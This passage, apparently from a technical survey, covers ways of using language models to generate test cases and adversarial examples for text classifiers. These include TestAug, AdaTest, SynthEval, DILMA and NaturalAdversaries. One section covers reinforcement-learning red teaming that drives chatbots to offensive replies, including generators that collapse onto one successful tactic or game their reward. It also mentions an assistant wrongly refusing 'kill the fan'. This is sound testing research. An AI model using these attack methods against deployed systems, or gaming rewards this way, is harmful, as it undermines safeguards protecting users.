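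When a rewrite can inherit the label of its seed, the choice of method depends on what the tester can see and what the tests are for. A tester who can see the classifier's scores and wants many failures cheaply can use masked-word replacement with insertion, preferably together with a method that adds phrases. A tester who sees only the classifier's answers needs whole-text rewriting, which cost Bethany and colleagues 30 to 50 US cents per claim. To compare classifiers, a tester can have a language model rewrite the seeds without consulting any of the classifiers, and should then keep all the rewrites.

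## Writing new test cases from a description and a few seeds

A language model can also write test examples without starting from an existing text. The tester names a capability, which is something the classifier should be able to do, and the label that every example of it should have. The capability might be recognising negated praise, with "negative" as the expected label. Any sentence that fits this description is a valid test, whatever its subject or wording. But no person has labelled the sentence, so the expected label is correct only if the description implies it and the model followed the description.

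### TestAug, step by step

Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *TestAug*, built a pipeline of this kind around GPT-3, a generative model that newer ones have long since replaced. For sentiment and duplicate questions, they took their descriptions and seeds from CheckList, the template-based test collection. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that consists of the description and three randomly chosen seeds. For negated praise, the description was "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word." The seeds were "No one enjoys that pilot", "No one admires the seat" and "No one appreciates that airline", each on its own line in curly brackets. Without the brackets, GPT-3 tended to write long sentences unlike the seeds.
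2. Let GPT-3 continue the list. It added "No one appreciates that air traffic controller".
3. Remove outputs that don't fit the description.
4. Turn the remaining outputs into templates. "Appreciates" appears in both a seed and the output, and the seed's template had a slot there for any positive verb. The program puts the slot back and fills it with the other verbs on its list, such as "admires" and "enjoys".

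Step 3 is necessary because GPT-3 often got the content wrong. One description asked for texts in which the writer had expected something negative but found it neutral. GPT-3 wrote "This food isn't bad, but I wasn't expecting much." This fails because the first half isn't negative and the second half isn't neutral. For an inference test whose expected label was "entailment", GPT-3 paired "Joe isn't at the party" with "Joe is at the party", which is a contradiction. It also made format errors, such as writing one sentence when the task needed two.

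To build the filter, two members of the team judged 30 to 50 outputs for each description. If at least 90% were valid (80% for inference), they used the outputs unfiltered. For other sentiment and duplicate-question descriptions, they labelled more outputs until they had at least 100 valid and 100 invalid ones, then trained a RoBERTa classifier to tell them apart. The share of valid outputs varied widely:

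| What the description asked for | Task | Valid before filtering | Filter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated praise | Sentiment | 91.0% | No filter |
| Negated praise with neutral words in the middle | Sentiment | 65.3% | 91.5% |
| Things someone should and should not do | Duplicate questions | 97.3% | No filter |
| "More" with an adjective, "less" with its opposite | Duplicate questions | 51.1% | 92.0% |
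| Swapped active and passive actions | Duplicate questions | 47.1% | 93.0% |

Yang and colleagues write that filter accuracy was always above 90% for these two tasks, but their results include three filters between 87% and 90%. The unfiltered descriptions are a bigger concern, because about one in eleven negated-praise outputs was invalid and nothing removed them. A sample of 30 to 50 is also too small to establish a 90% rate. If 36 of 40 outputs are valid, the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%.

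### Yield, agreement and limits

TestAug generated 3,275 new sentences from 292 seeds for sentiment (11.2 times as many), 4,976 from 150 for inference (33.2 times), and 6,427 from 124 for duplicate questions (51.8 times, though the paper reports 50.4). Template expansion turned 29 sentiment templates into 1,441 more.

Yang and colleagues estimate that this saved at least 98% of the manual effort, but their calculation assumes that new templates take no manual effort. The team had to label at least 200 outputs for each of the fifteen descriptions that needed a filter, or at least 3,000 sentences in total. A filter can screen any number of further outputs for the same description, but testing a new capability may require training another filter.

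The two annotators agreed on the validity of 95.0% of 461 sentiment outputs, 91.0% of 401 duplicate-question outputs and 96.8% of 156 inference outputs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74, 0.81 and 0.75 respectively. Both annotators had helped write the guidelines, so independent annotators would probably agree less often.

TestAug could not produce usable cases for extractive question answering, in which a passage, a question and an answer copied from the passage have to fit together. It also did poorly on logic and arithmetic, and GPT-3 refused to write hateful text. These were limits of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In *BARRED* (2026), Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, to write multi-turn conversations and structured research plans, each meant to follow or break a stated rule.

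In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) make a different criticism, that TestAug found no new patterns beyond its existing templates. That is a little harsh on its sentences. Starting from a template that produces sentences like "No one enjoys that seat", GPT-3 also wrote "This is not an easy service to appreciate", which has a different structure. But it's true that people had chosen every capability in advance.

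### Letting the model choose what to test

*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also has the model write the descriptions. Its prompt has four parts: the task and setting, definitions of terms such as "template" and "label", guidance on quality, and an output format. The guidance includes an instruction to score each template for fluency and return only those that get at least 9.5 out of 10. A program then fills the templates, and RoBERTa varies some of the words.

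Five existing classifiers check the labels by voting on each case. The program discards a case as too easy if all five give the expected label, keeps it if three or four do, and has GPT-3.5 rewrite it if fewer do. The program then adds typos, related words, personal attributes and adversarial attacks. After a final vote, it removes only the cases that all five classifiers label as expected, so a case can stay in the set even if all five reject its label.

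AutoTestForge's finished test sets produced an average error rate of 30.9% on four sentiment classifiers, compared with 16.0% for CheckList and 17.8% for TestAug. Discarding easy cases, adding attacks and mislabeling cases all raise the error rate, so the difference does not show that AutoTestForge finds twice as many real errors. Two of the four classifiers were also among the five voters, so the voting removed some cases that they got right.

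Comparing the templates alone, before the extra edits, is fairer. The sentiment tests that models designed from scratch had error rates of 15.3% for GPT-4, 11.6% for Claude 3 Opus and 28.0% for Llama 3 70B. Human-written templates had a rate of 16.0%, so the model-written ones had no consistent advantage.

When Xing and colleagues tested large language models as sentiment classifiers, the finished test sets built from human-written templates produced more errors (35.3%) than those built from model-written ones (20.5%). They suspect that model-written templates stay close to patterns that language models already handle well. But when the task was to judge whether two texts are similar, model-written tests produced more errors for three of the four models. Testers therefore have good reason to collect ideas from both people and models.

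Ideas for capabilities to test can also come from data or documents. *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) grouped real Amazon reviews by similarity and used the groups to prompt a model for tests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) started from developers' published safety claims about their models, and found that an existing benchmark covered only 17 of the 29 claims that could be tested with prompts.

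### Label first or text first

The tester can put the expected label in the prompt, or have the model write a text and label it afterward. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) calls these the two poles of data generation in its field. Writing the text first can produce very uneven labels. *Self-Instruct* (2022) reports that when a model wrote examples this way for detecting grammatical errors, most of the sentences were grammatical. Choosing the label first lets the tester decide how many examples of each label to collect.

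When a model writes a test case for a specified label, its wording may give the label away. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5 write passages with true-or-false questions and specified each answer in advance. Questions whose answer was "false" often contained words like "only" or "just", as in "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?" In one set of 1,000 generated questions, 230 contained such words, compared with 31 in 1,000 real ones.

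A RoBERTa classifier trained on that generated set scored only 0.19 on real questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After GPT-3.5 rephrased each question without seeing the answer, the score rose to 0.77. The number of questions with suspicious words fell only to 208, so those words were probably only part of the problem. Leaks like these make test examples too easy, because a classifier can get them right without the capability being tested.

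Training a very simple classifier on part of the generated set takes little compute and can show whether superficial cues give away the labels. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Khan and Tiwari compared a neural network of 421 million parameters with classifiers that only weigh word counts, on six tasks made of generated text. The word-count classifiers were right 89.9% of the time and the network 84.2%, although two of the tasks were new to the network. Individual words evidently revealed a lot about the labels.

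*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a stricter form of label-first generation for legal letters. A program first samples the facts of a letter, such as its deadline and any sanction, then computes the labels from those facts by fixed rules, and finally produces the text. The designers also check that length, metadata or a single phrase can't predict the label better than chance. This works well when the label follows from stated facts, but less well for sentiment, which depends on how a reader interprets the whole text.

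For most tasks, the best compromise is to choose the label before generating the text, then have someone who hasn't seen that label assign one independently. Models can do some of this checking. Mazza and Levi had one model argue for the intended label while two others judged the text. They were mainly producing training data, and a classifier trained on the checked texts was right 85% of the time on human-curated tests, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked texts. For a test set, people should make the final decision on each label. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) kept generated cases only if a person approved the label, and a later blind review of 100 cases confirmed 98% of the labels.

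### How specific to be and how many seeds to use

A description should specify the construction under test, because classifiers can handle one form of negation and fail on another. Zhao and colleagues found that DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, was right 99.8% of the time on sentences like "This book is not awful", 46.9% on those like "I don't think this book is awful" and 6.0% on those like "I can't find anything awful to say about this book". A single test for "negation" would average these results and hide the differences. Larger models have similar gaps. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed greatly when a prefix such as "un-" replaced the word "not", although the meaning was the same.

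The description should leave everything else open, including the subject, setting and length. Each added requirement is also something the generator can get wrong. In TestAug, the share of valid outputs fell from 91.0% to 65.3% when the description of negated praise also required neutral words in the middle.

Seeds show the generator the format and style the tester wants, but the generator may copy them too closely. All three seeds in TestAug's airline prompt had the form "No one" plus a verb and an object, and GPT-3's output repeated that form and one of the verbs. TestAug's expansion step then favours copying, because an output can become a template only if it shares a word with a seed. *BARE* (2025) also reports that, on one of its tasks, a model kept repeating phrases from the examples in its prompt.

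The best number of seeds depends on the task. Li and colleagues compared prompts with zero, one, three and five examples, and prompts that had no examples but named a topic from a list of 500. They judged each method by training a classifier on its output together with 100 real texts. Prompts with three or five examples worked best for film-review sentiment and news topics, while prompts that named a topic worked best on three other tasks. Prompts with neither examples nor topics did poorly on most tasks and produced the most repetitive text.

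A sensible default is to write ten or more seeds with different structures and show the generator three at a time, chosen at random. A program should also pick the subject and construction for each request. In a similar system by Mazza and Levi, a model lists the ways in which cases under a rule can differ, and the program draws one of these and a label for each new case. For a rule about users who repeat themselves, the list included a message that changes a single word to its opposite, so the user seems to be repeating themselves but is asking something new.

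The generator may also lack the capability it is supposed to test. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took prompts that models had completed correctly and added a negation. The models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. Keeping the same answer is a mistake like naming Paris when asked for a city that is not in France. Writing a negated sentence is a different and probably easier task, but a tester shouldn't assume that the generator gets negation right.

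### A specification for a negation test

The specification below is for a classifier that labels hotel reviews positive or negative. The specification uses two terms from *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). The *cue* is the expression that negates, such as "never", and the *scope* is the part of the sentence that the cue affects.

**Capability:** recognising that negation can turn praise into a complaint.

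**Expected label:** negative.

The generator receives this instruction: "Write one or two sentences from a hotel guest's review. The guest denies that something was good. This denial is the only complaint in the text."

**Include a text only if all of these are true:**

1. A negation cue has words of praise in its scope.
2. Removing the negation, and repairing the grammar if necessary, would make the text positive.
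3. Nothing else in the text is negative. "The room wasn't clean and it stank" fails, because the classifier could get it right from "stank" alone.
4. A reader who sees only this text would call it negative.

**Exclude:**

- texts in which the negation strengthens the praise, such as "I have never had such a lovely room"
- faint criticism that may still be positive, such as "It wasn't the best hotel in Rome"
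- denied complaints, such as "The bed wasn't bad"
- negative prefixes, as in "unhelpful", which need their own test
- sarcasm, questions and other people's opinions.

The first four seeds are "The staff were never helpful," "Nobody could call this a quiet room," "I can't say we enjoyed the breakfast," and "At no point did we feel welcome." The tester should add at least six more with other sentence structures.

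The program varies each request by picking a kind of cue, its distance from the praise, and a subject. The four kinds of cue are "not", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", and phrases like "I can't say". There are three distances and five subjects, such as the staff or the breakfast. This gives 60 combinations, and five texts for each make 300 candidates.

This test needs a second one in which the guest denies a complaint, as in "Nothing about the room disappointed us", and the expected label is positive. A classifier that answers "negative" whenever it sees a negation cue would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second. DistilBERT came close to these scores on one pair of templates in Zhao and colleagues' study. It was right 88.7% of the time when the writer couldn't find anything *nice* to say about a book, but 6.0% of the time when the writer couldn't find anything *awful* to say.

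Before generating all 300 candidates, the tester should produce about 40 and have two people label them without seeing the expected label. If they reject more than a few, the rejected texts will often show that the description lacks an exclusion rule. Fixing the description then takes less work than filtering the full set later.

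## Steering generation toward the classifier's mistakes

A generator that works only from a description has no information about the target classifier, so most of the tests it writes for an accurate classifier will expose no failure. A larger share will expose failures if the tester runs the classifier during generation and uses its outputs to guide what the generator writes next or to choose which texts people read.

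*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes such a search with the formula x_{t+1} ~ π(· | H_t), where H_t is the record of past tests and their outcomes, and π is the rule that picks the next test. The paper calls a single wrong answer a failure case, and a recurring pattern of wrong answers with a common cause a failure mode. All the methods in this section can produce failure cases. They differ more in how many failure modes those cases represent.

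### A person and a generator in a loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, in which GPT-3 proposes tests and a person decides which to keep. A test is a text with an expectation, such as "the answer should not be negative". It also has a failure score, which for this expectation is the classifier's probability for "negative". The user sorts the tests into topics, arranged like folders on a computer. Each round has five steps:

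1. The program picks about seven tests from the current topic for the prompt. It prefers those with high failure scores and puts the highest last, because the end of a prompt influences GPT-3 most.
2. GPT-3 continues the list with one new test. The program repeats the request until it has 25 to 150 proposals.
3. The target classifier scores the proposals, and the program sorts them by failure score.
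4. The user reads the top few and accepts those that are valid and fit the topic.
5. The accepted tests become available for the next prompt.

One user accepted these four suggestions in turn while testing a commercial sentiment classifier. All four are negative, so the classifier fails when it assigns a high probability to "positive".

| Accepted test | What is new in it | Classifier's probability for "positive" |
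|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | The starting point | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | A food, and the negation moves to "think" | 0.28 |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | A more unusual dish | 0.60 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | A plainer food, and "very" before "good" | 0.94 |

The user began with a test that the classifier passed easily and didn't have to guess where the classifier would fail, because keeping the suggestions that came closer to failure was enough. This is a form of hill climbing, a search that repeatedly moves to a slightly better point nearby, and it can get stuck on one kind of sentence. To avoid this, AdaTest adds random noise to the scores when it chooses examples for the prompt, skips tests at random 25% of the time, and penalises any test that resembles one already chosen.

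Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, the template method, in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning. Participants tested the sentiment classifier and GPT-2, used for autocomplete. For each task they received four tests that the model passed and had eight minutes to find failures. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. Both tools showed the model's scores live, so the difference didn't come from faster feedback.

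Some of these failures were in areas where CheckList had found almost none. The same classifier had failed on only 4% of the clearly positive sentences generated from CheckList's templates, and on 0% of the negated positives. With AdaTest, participants found that the classifier labelled "I really like this place" neutral, although it got "I really liked this place" right. It also labelled "I couldn't wait to leave" positive. A low error rate on a template is apparently weak evidence of how a classifier will handle sentences that differ from it by a few words.

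The second study had 24 participants with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for harmless political statements that Perspective, a toxicity classifier used to moderate comments, would label toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes writing their own statements with live predictions, then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Since AdaTest always came second, practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of at most 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

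Six other participants then judged whether they could appropriately post the statements themselves. Statements passed about twice as often when the writer shared the political views expressed as when the writer was playing a role. The quality of human-approved tests therefore depends partly on who approves them.

Human approval matters especially in AdaTest because sorting by failure score also moves invalid tests to the top. GPT-3 generated "I'm tired of being silenced" for a topic that was meant to contain no negative sentences. A classifier that labels this sentence negative is right, but the test still gets a high failure score. Unchecked rewrites have the same problem.

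The tests become partly specific to the classifier that guided the search. Most topics built against Microsoft's classifier immediately exposed failures in Google's, but the immigration topic did so only after another round of suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself". The enlarged topic then exposed no failures in Amazon's classifier until one more round of suggestions. Comparing the three companies on the first set of tests would therefore have been unfair to Microsoft.

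A repair can also cause new errors. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a RoBERTa classifier on accepted tests that included neutral statements about immigration, it often answered "neutral" even for strongly worded sentences such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". The tester has to run the loop again on each new version, because the old tests are now part of the training data and won't reveal such side effects.

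AdaTest mainly misses failures in topics that nobody opens, although it can suggest topic names. In one case study, a team had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to test a classifier that finds tasks in emails. Two members then used AdaTest and, within an hour, found new kinds of failure, including sentences like "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". Since the team had used the same language model before, the gain probably came from AdaTest's feedback loop.

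### Disagreement with a second model

SynthEval, the source of the previous section's figures on negation, postpones the human work until a program has narrowed down the texts. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, both to write the sentences and as a reference model whose answers they compared with the target's. For sentiment, the process was as follows:

1. The program takes the first five words of sentences from film reviews, and Llama 2 continues each one. It keeps only the first complete sentence, until it has 100,000.
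2. The target classifier and Llama 2 both label every sentence. Llama 2 sees four labelled examples in its prompt.
3. The program calculates the gap between the two models and keeps the 10,000 sentences with the widest gap.
4. People read these sentences, look for phrases that recur, and guess what is causing the errors.
5. They turn each guess into a template with a known label, fill it with many different words, and run the target on the results.

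The gap is g(x) = |p_f(ŷ | x) − p_r(ŷ | x)|, where ŷ is the label to which the target assigns the highest probability, and p_f and p_r are the probabilities that the target and the reference model assign to it. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so nobody has to label the 100,000 sentences.

One of the targets was a large RoBERTa classifier trained on 15 sentiment datasets. It was right 92.4% of the time on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, but did very badly when a writer stated an opinion and then withdrew it. The table shows one example from each template.

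| Example | Expected label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." | Positive | 10.17% |
| "I was wrong. I thought this book was awful." | Positive | 0.56% |
| "I thought this book was nice. I was wrong." | Negative | 57.29% |
| "I was wrong. I thought this book was nice." | Negative | 10.86% |
| "I thought this book was awful. But I was wrong." | Positive | 22.5% |

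In the first four templates, the program also varied the sentence that withdraws the opinion. The last template always ends with "But I was wrong", and RoBERTa failed 3,731 of its 4,814 sentences. This template is a separate test from the similarly worded one with 10.17% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe the classifiers as highly accurate when the writer gives praise and then withdraws it, but 57.29% accuracy is little better than guessing between two labels.

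Step 5 turns individual failures into evidence of a failure mode. A wide gap on one sentence might have many causes, but testing thousands of sentences with the same construction shows whether that construction is the problem. Some failures have no fixed form, such as the classifiers' frequent misreading of irony. The team noticed this problem but could not write a template for it, so the final tests do not cover irony.

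A program can do some of the sorting in step 4. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) used a language model to summarise failures of a voice assistant for cars, then grouped the summaries by similarity. An expert from BMW read 20 tests from each group and judged all the proposed failure types realistic. In one, the assistant refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it treated "kill" as a sign of harmful intent.

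When the gap is wide, either model could be wrong. On SST-2, Llama 2 was right 93.0% of the time, only slightly more often than RoBERTa. If their errors were independent, RoBERTa alone would be wrong on about 7.1% of sentences, Llama 2 alone on 6.5%, and both on 0.5%. Nearly half of the disagreements would then be Llama 2's mistakes. These mistakes take up the readers' time, but they don't produce bad labels as long as people write the templates and decide the expected labels.

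Errors that the two models share are a more serious problem. With only two labels, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so comparing answers cannot reveal a shared error. With more labels they could give different wrong answers, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same one. This was more common between related models and between more accurate ones. Replacing Llama 2 with a better model would reduce the false alarms, but its remaining errors might overlap more with those of a strong target.

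A majority vote among several reference models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about law, a different task from classification. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This suggests flagging a text when *any* reference model disagrees with the target, though that leaves more texts to read. The reference models should come from different families, and preferably not from the target's.

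SynthEval is also limited because the same model writes the sentences and serves as the reference. Constructions that Llama 2 rarely writes will rarely enter the pool, however badly the target classifier handles them.

### Training the generator on the classifier's behaviour

AdaTest and SynthEval change only the generator's prompts, but a tester can also train the generator itself. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) did this with a masked language model in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, and called the method DILMA. To attack a RoBERTa classifier without using its internals, they trained a substitute classifier, an older recurrent network, on half of the target's training data.

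For each seed x with label y, DILMA starts from the same pretrained language model and repeats a short cycle. The language model proposes a rewrite x′, the substitute scores it, and the program adjusts the last layers of the language model to reduce

L = β(1 − D(x, x′))² − log(1 − C_y(x′)).

Here C_y(x′) is the substitute's probability for the seed's label. The second term falls as this probability falls, so it pushes the language model toward rewrites that fool the substitute. D is another network's estimate of the edit distance, roughly the number of words that differ between the two texts. β sets the weight of the first term, which is smallest when D is 1. Adjusting the language model requires calculating how a small change in its parameters would affect L. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that normally prevents this calculation, so DILMA uses a smooth approximation of the choice.

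On SST-2, DILMA lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 57% without the edit-distance term and to 53% with it. The 94% figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the target classifier's accuracy on this dataset as 82%. Sampling rewrites from the language model with no training lowered accuracy to 72%, so random variation explains much of the drop. DILMA was less effective on news topics, where it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 82%.

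Nothing in the formula preserves the true label, and some of the printed examples have clearly lost it. For example, the negative phrase "flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy". When Fursov and colleagues asked crowd workers to label a sample of DILMA's rewrites, the majority label matched the expected one only about 70% of the time. The rate was about the same for the older attacks in the comparison. Part of the measured fall in accuracy therefore comes from counting correct answers as errors when the rewrite has changed the true label.

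DILMA finds errors that the target shares with the substitute, since a rewrite has to fool the substitute first, but it misses errors that only the target makes. A disagreement filter misses the shared errors instead, so a tester who can run both will find more than with either alone.

Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (*NaturalAdversaries*, 2022) trained a generator to write new texts instead of rewriting seeds. Their method first identifies the words that most influenced the target classifier's answer to each text. One version uses LIME, which removes words from a text, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The other calculates each word's influence from the classifier's internal parameters. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on sequences made up of the influential words, a label and the full text. To produce a test, they gave it the influential words from a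 text and the opposite label. For example, if certain words had led the classifier to answer "hateful", GPT-2 had to use them in a text that was not hateful.

For each method, three people judged the label and naturalness of 150 examples. The comparison included two word-level attacks, TextFooler and HotFlip. HotFlip uses the classifier's internal parameters to choose replacement words.

| Method | Hate speech: natural | Hate speech: fooled target | Inference: natural | Inference: fooled target |
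|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 57% | 57% |
| HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 64% | 33% |
| NaturalAdversaries with LIME | 67% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| NaturalAdversaries with internal access | 73% | 21% | 89% | 27% |

NaturalAdversaries produced the most natural texts but fooled the target less than half as often as TextFooler on hate speech, and about half as often on inference. The comparison is a little unfair because TextFooler keeps testing replacements against the target until one works, while GPT-2 writes its text without querying the target again. Success rates of 21% to 31% are also respectable when people have checked the labels. The version that used the classifier's internal parameters fooled it less often than the version that used only its outputs.

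It's less clear how much the steering contributed. The hate speech texts from the LIME version fooled the target classifier 30% of the time, but they fooled a different classifier that wasn't used to produce them 55% of the time. The second classifier may simply have been weaker. A comparison with GPT-2 given randomly chosen words would show how much the influential words matter. Gabriel and colleagues also acknowledge that a single word may not determine a classifier's answer. A method built on influential words is unlikely to reveal that RoBERTa ignores "I was wrong", because that error concerns how two sentences relate.

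### Rewarding the generator for failures

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a text, a program gives it a numerical reward, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely. This method needs no seed texts and can run for as long as the tester's budget allows. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) applies it to classifiers, on the grounds that word-swapping methods don't specifically optimise for one target's weaknesses. The best evidence about the side effects of reinforcement learning comes from research on chatbots.

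Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, looked for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The question generator and the chatbot both used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and a separate classifier judged the replies. From the prompt "List of questions to ask someone", Gopher wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The researchers then steered Gopher toward such questions in stages, first by putting successful questions in the prompt as examples, then by training Gopher on them, and finally by using reinforcement learning with a reward for offensive replies.

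With the strongest version of the reward, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The generator repeatedly produced questions like "If you were invisible, what would you do?" because they worked well. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have seen a more than tenfold improvement and missed that most of the new failures came from variations on one idea.

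*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with smaller models and found a similar trade-off. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each question shares with the others, so a higher score means a more repetitive set.

| How the generator produced its questions | Self-BLEU | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.00 | 1.67% |
| Prompt with successful examples | 39.48 | 14.7% |
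| Training on questions from the second method | 50.96 | 42.05% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 59.48 | 68.91% |

Adding examples to the prompt made the success rate almost nine times as high and barely increased repetition. Training raised the success rate further but reduced diversity much more. Adding examples also takes the fewest resources and is close to what AdaTest does.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains why the reward makes the output less varied. Suppose that one question succeeds 60% of the time and a hundred others each succeed 50% of the time. The generator earns the highest average reward by always asking the first, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a question is new. The training objective therefore adds to the tendency language models already have to repeat themselves.

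The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

E[R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)],

where R is the reward, π is the generator under training, π₀ is the original model, and KL measures how far their word probabilities have moved apart. Perez and colleagues used such a penalty, and the "invisible" questions appeared when they made it weak. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as a set written by paid human adversaries. Hong and colleagues tried several strengths and found that none gave both high diversity and high success. Making the generator's word choices more random had only a limited effect.

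What worked better was a reward for novelty. Hong and colleagues stored every text written during training and subtracted a penalty for similarity to the stored texts, measured once by shared word sequences and once by meaning. If φ(x) is a vector that represents the meaning of x, the second part is

B(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over all earlier texts x′.

The reward then shrinks each time a success is repeated. In the experiments, this produced more varied texts than the ordinary reward, with a success rate at least as high. The tester has to choose how much weight to give the novelty reward, since too much would make novelty more important than finding failures.

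Later studies found limits to this remedy. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding semantic difference from past outputs encourages diversity at first but becomes less effective as training continues. A generator can also vary its wording while relying on a few tactics. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that such a generator could score well on the usual diversity measures. *PIPETTE* (2026) found the same weakness in the methods it studied, whose coverage of new attacks stopped improving during training.

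Beutel and colleagues first have a language model write a long and varied list of goals, which don't have to be effective. They then train a generator to achieve each goal, using a separate automatic check for each one. They also show the generator its earlier attempts and reward it more for differing from them in style or tactics. For a classifier test, the goals could be the capabilities and constructions in a specification, so that success with one form of negation wouldn't count as success with another.

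Generators still often come to produce less varied texts when the reward covers only success. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained three generators this way and measured the average difference in meaning among the texts each wrote for the same goal. By the end of training, this difference had fallen to 61% to 63% of its original value, while success had risen. Part of the decline came from the texts getting longer. In two of the three runs, diversity rose before it fell, so a check early in training would have missed the problem.

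A test for a text classifier needs a correct label. The questions in Perez and colleagues' chatbot study did not, because the reward depended on whether the chatbot's reply was offensive. Suppose a generator has to write negative reviews and earns a reward whenever the classifier answers "positive". It can earn the full reward by writing positive reviews. The reward therefore has to include a judge model's check that the text is negative, and training will favour any text the judge wrongly labels negative. Perez and colleagues recommend using an unreliable automatic judge only to find candidates, which people or other classifiers then check.

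### Cost, access and blind spots

The methods need different things from the target, and each tends to miss a different kind of error.

| Method | Access to the target | Main cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTest | Scores, or at least answers | A person's attention in every round | Those in topics nobody opens |
| SynthEval | Probabilities | Labelling 100,000 sentences with two models, then reading | Those the reference model shares |
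| DILMA | None during generation, but similar training data | A substitute classifier and new training for each seed | Those the substitute does not share |
| NaturalAdversaries | Answers to many altered texts, or full internal access | Training a generator, then checking labels | Those that don't depend on particular words |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers to a very large number of texts | Training, plus a reliable judge of labels | Those unlike its first successes |

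For most testers, a loop like AdaTest's is the best place to start. It needs no training, and a person checks each label as the tests come in. The studies used GPT-3, but a current chat model can also read a list of past failures and follow instructions about what to vary. *From Insight to Exploit*, whose rewriting model received feedback after each failed attempt, shows that such a loop can run on the classifier's answers alone. Adding a disagreement filter helps when the team has run out of ideas, because it can find constructions nobody thought to look for.

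Reinforcement learning makes sense mainly for a team that must test many versions of a classifier and already has a dependable way to check labels. The team should count failures for each type of construction as well as in total, because fifty failures on "invisible" questions are closer to one finding than to fifty. With any method, testers should also keep a set of texts generated without feedback from the classifier, since these may contain kinds of failure that the search stopped exploring early on.

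## How often generated examples lose their label or read unnaturally

A generated test example can have three faults, sometimes at once. Its label may have *changed*, so readers agree on a label other than the expected one. Its label may be *ambiguous*, so readers disagree or can't decide. Or the text may be *unnatural*, even if its label is clear. The table shows each fault in a rewrite of the positive sentence "It ranks among Williams' best screen work". The first rewrite follows the example from Zhou and colleagues in the opening section, and the other two are invented.

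| Rewrite | Fault | Readers' likely label |
|---|---|---|
| "It ranks among Williams' worst screen work" | Changed label | Negative |
| "It ranks among Williams' strangest screen work" | Ambiguous label | Divided |
| "It ranks amid Williams' finest screen toil" | Unnatural text | Positive |

A changed label is the most harmful problem, because the test then counts a correct answer as an error. An unnatural example can still show whether the classifier is right if readers agree on its label, but an ambiguous one can't.

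In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) measured label changes and unnatural wording separately. They asked crowd workers whether each altered review was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. Workers saw the original only for the first question. All three attacks that the workers rated, including TextFooler, sometimes fooled the classifier by reversing the sentiment, which Xu and colleagues call a way to "cheat". Yet at the stronger of two attack settings, workers found TextFooler's output slightly more natural than real reviews.

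### When people check the meaning

Zhou and colleagues recalculated the reported success rates of five word-substitution attacks after excluding examples that people judged to have changed in meaning. BAE's rate fell from 99.6% to 11.7% and TextFooler's from 98.8% to 17.8%. A2T, which restricts its substitutions more tightly than the other attacks, had the smallest drop, from 80.1% to 45.2%.

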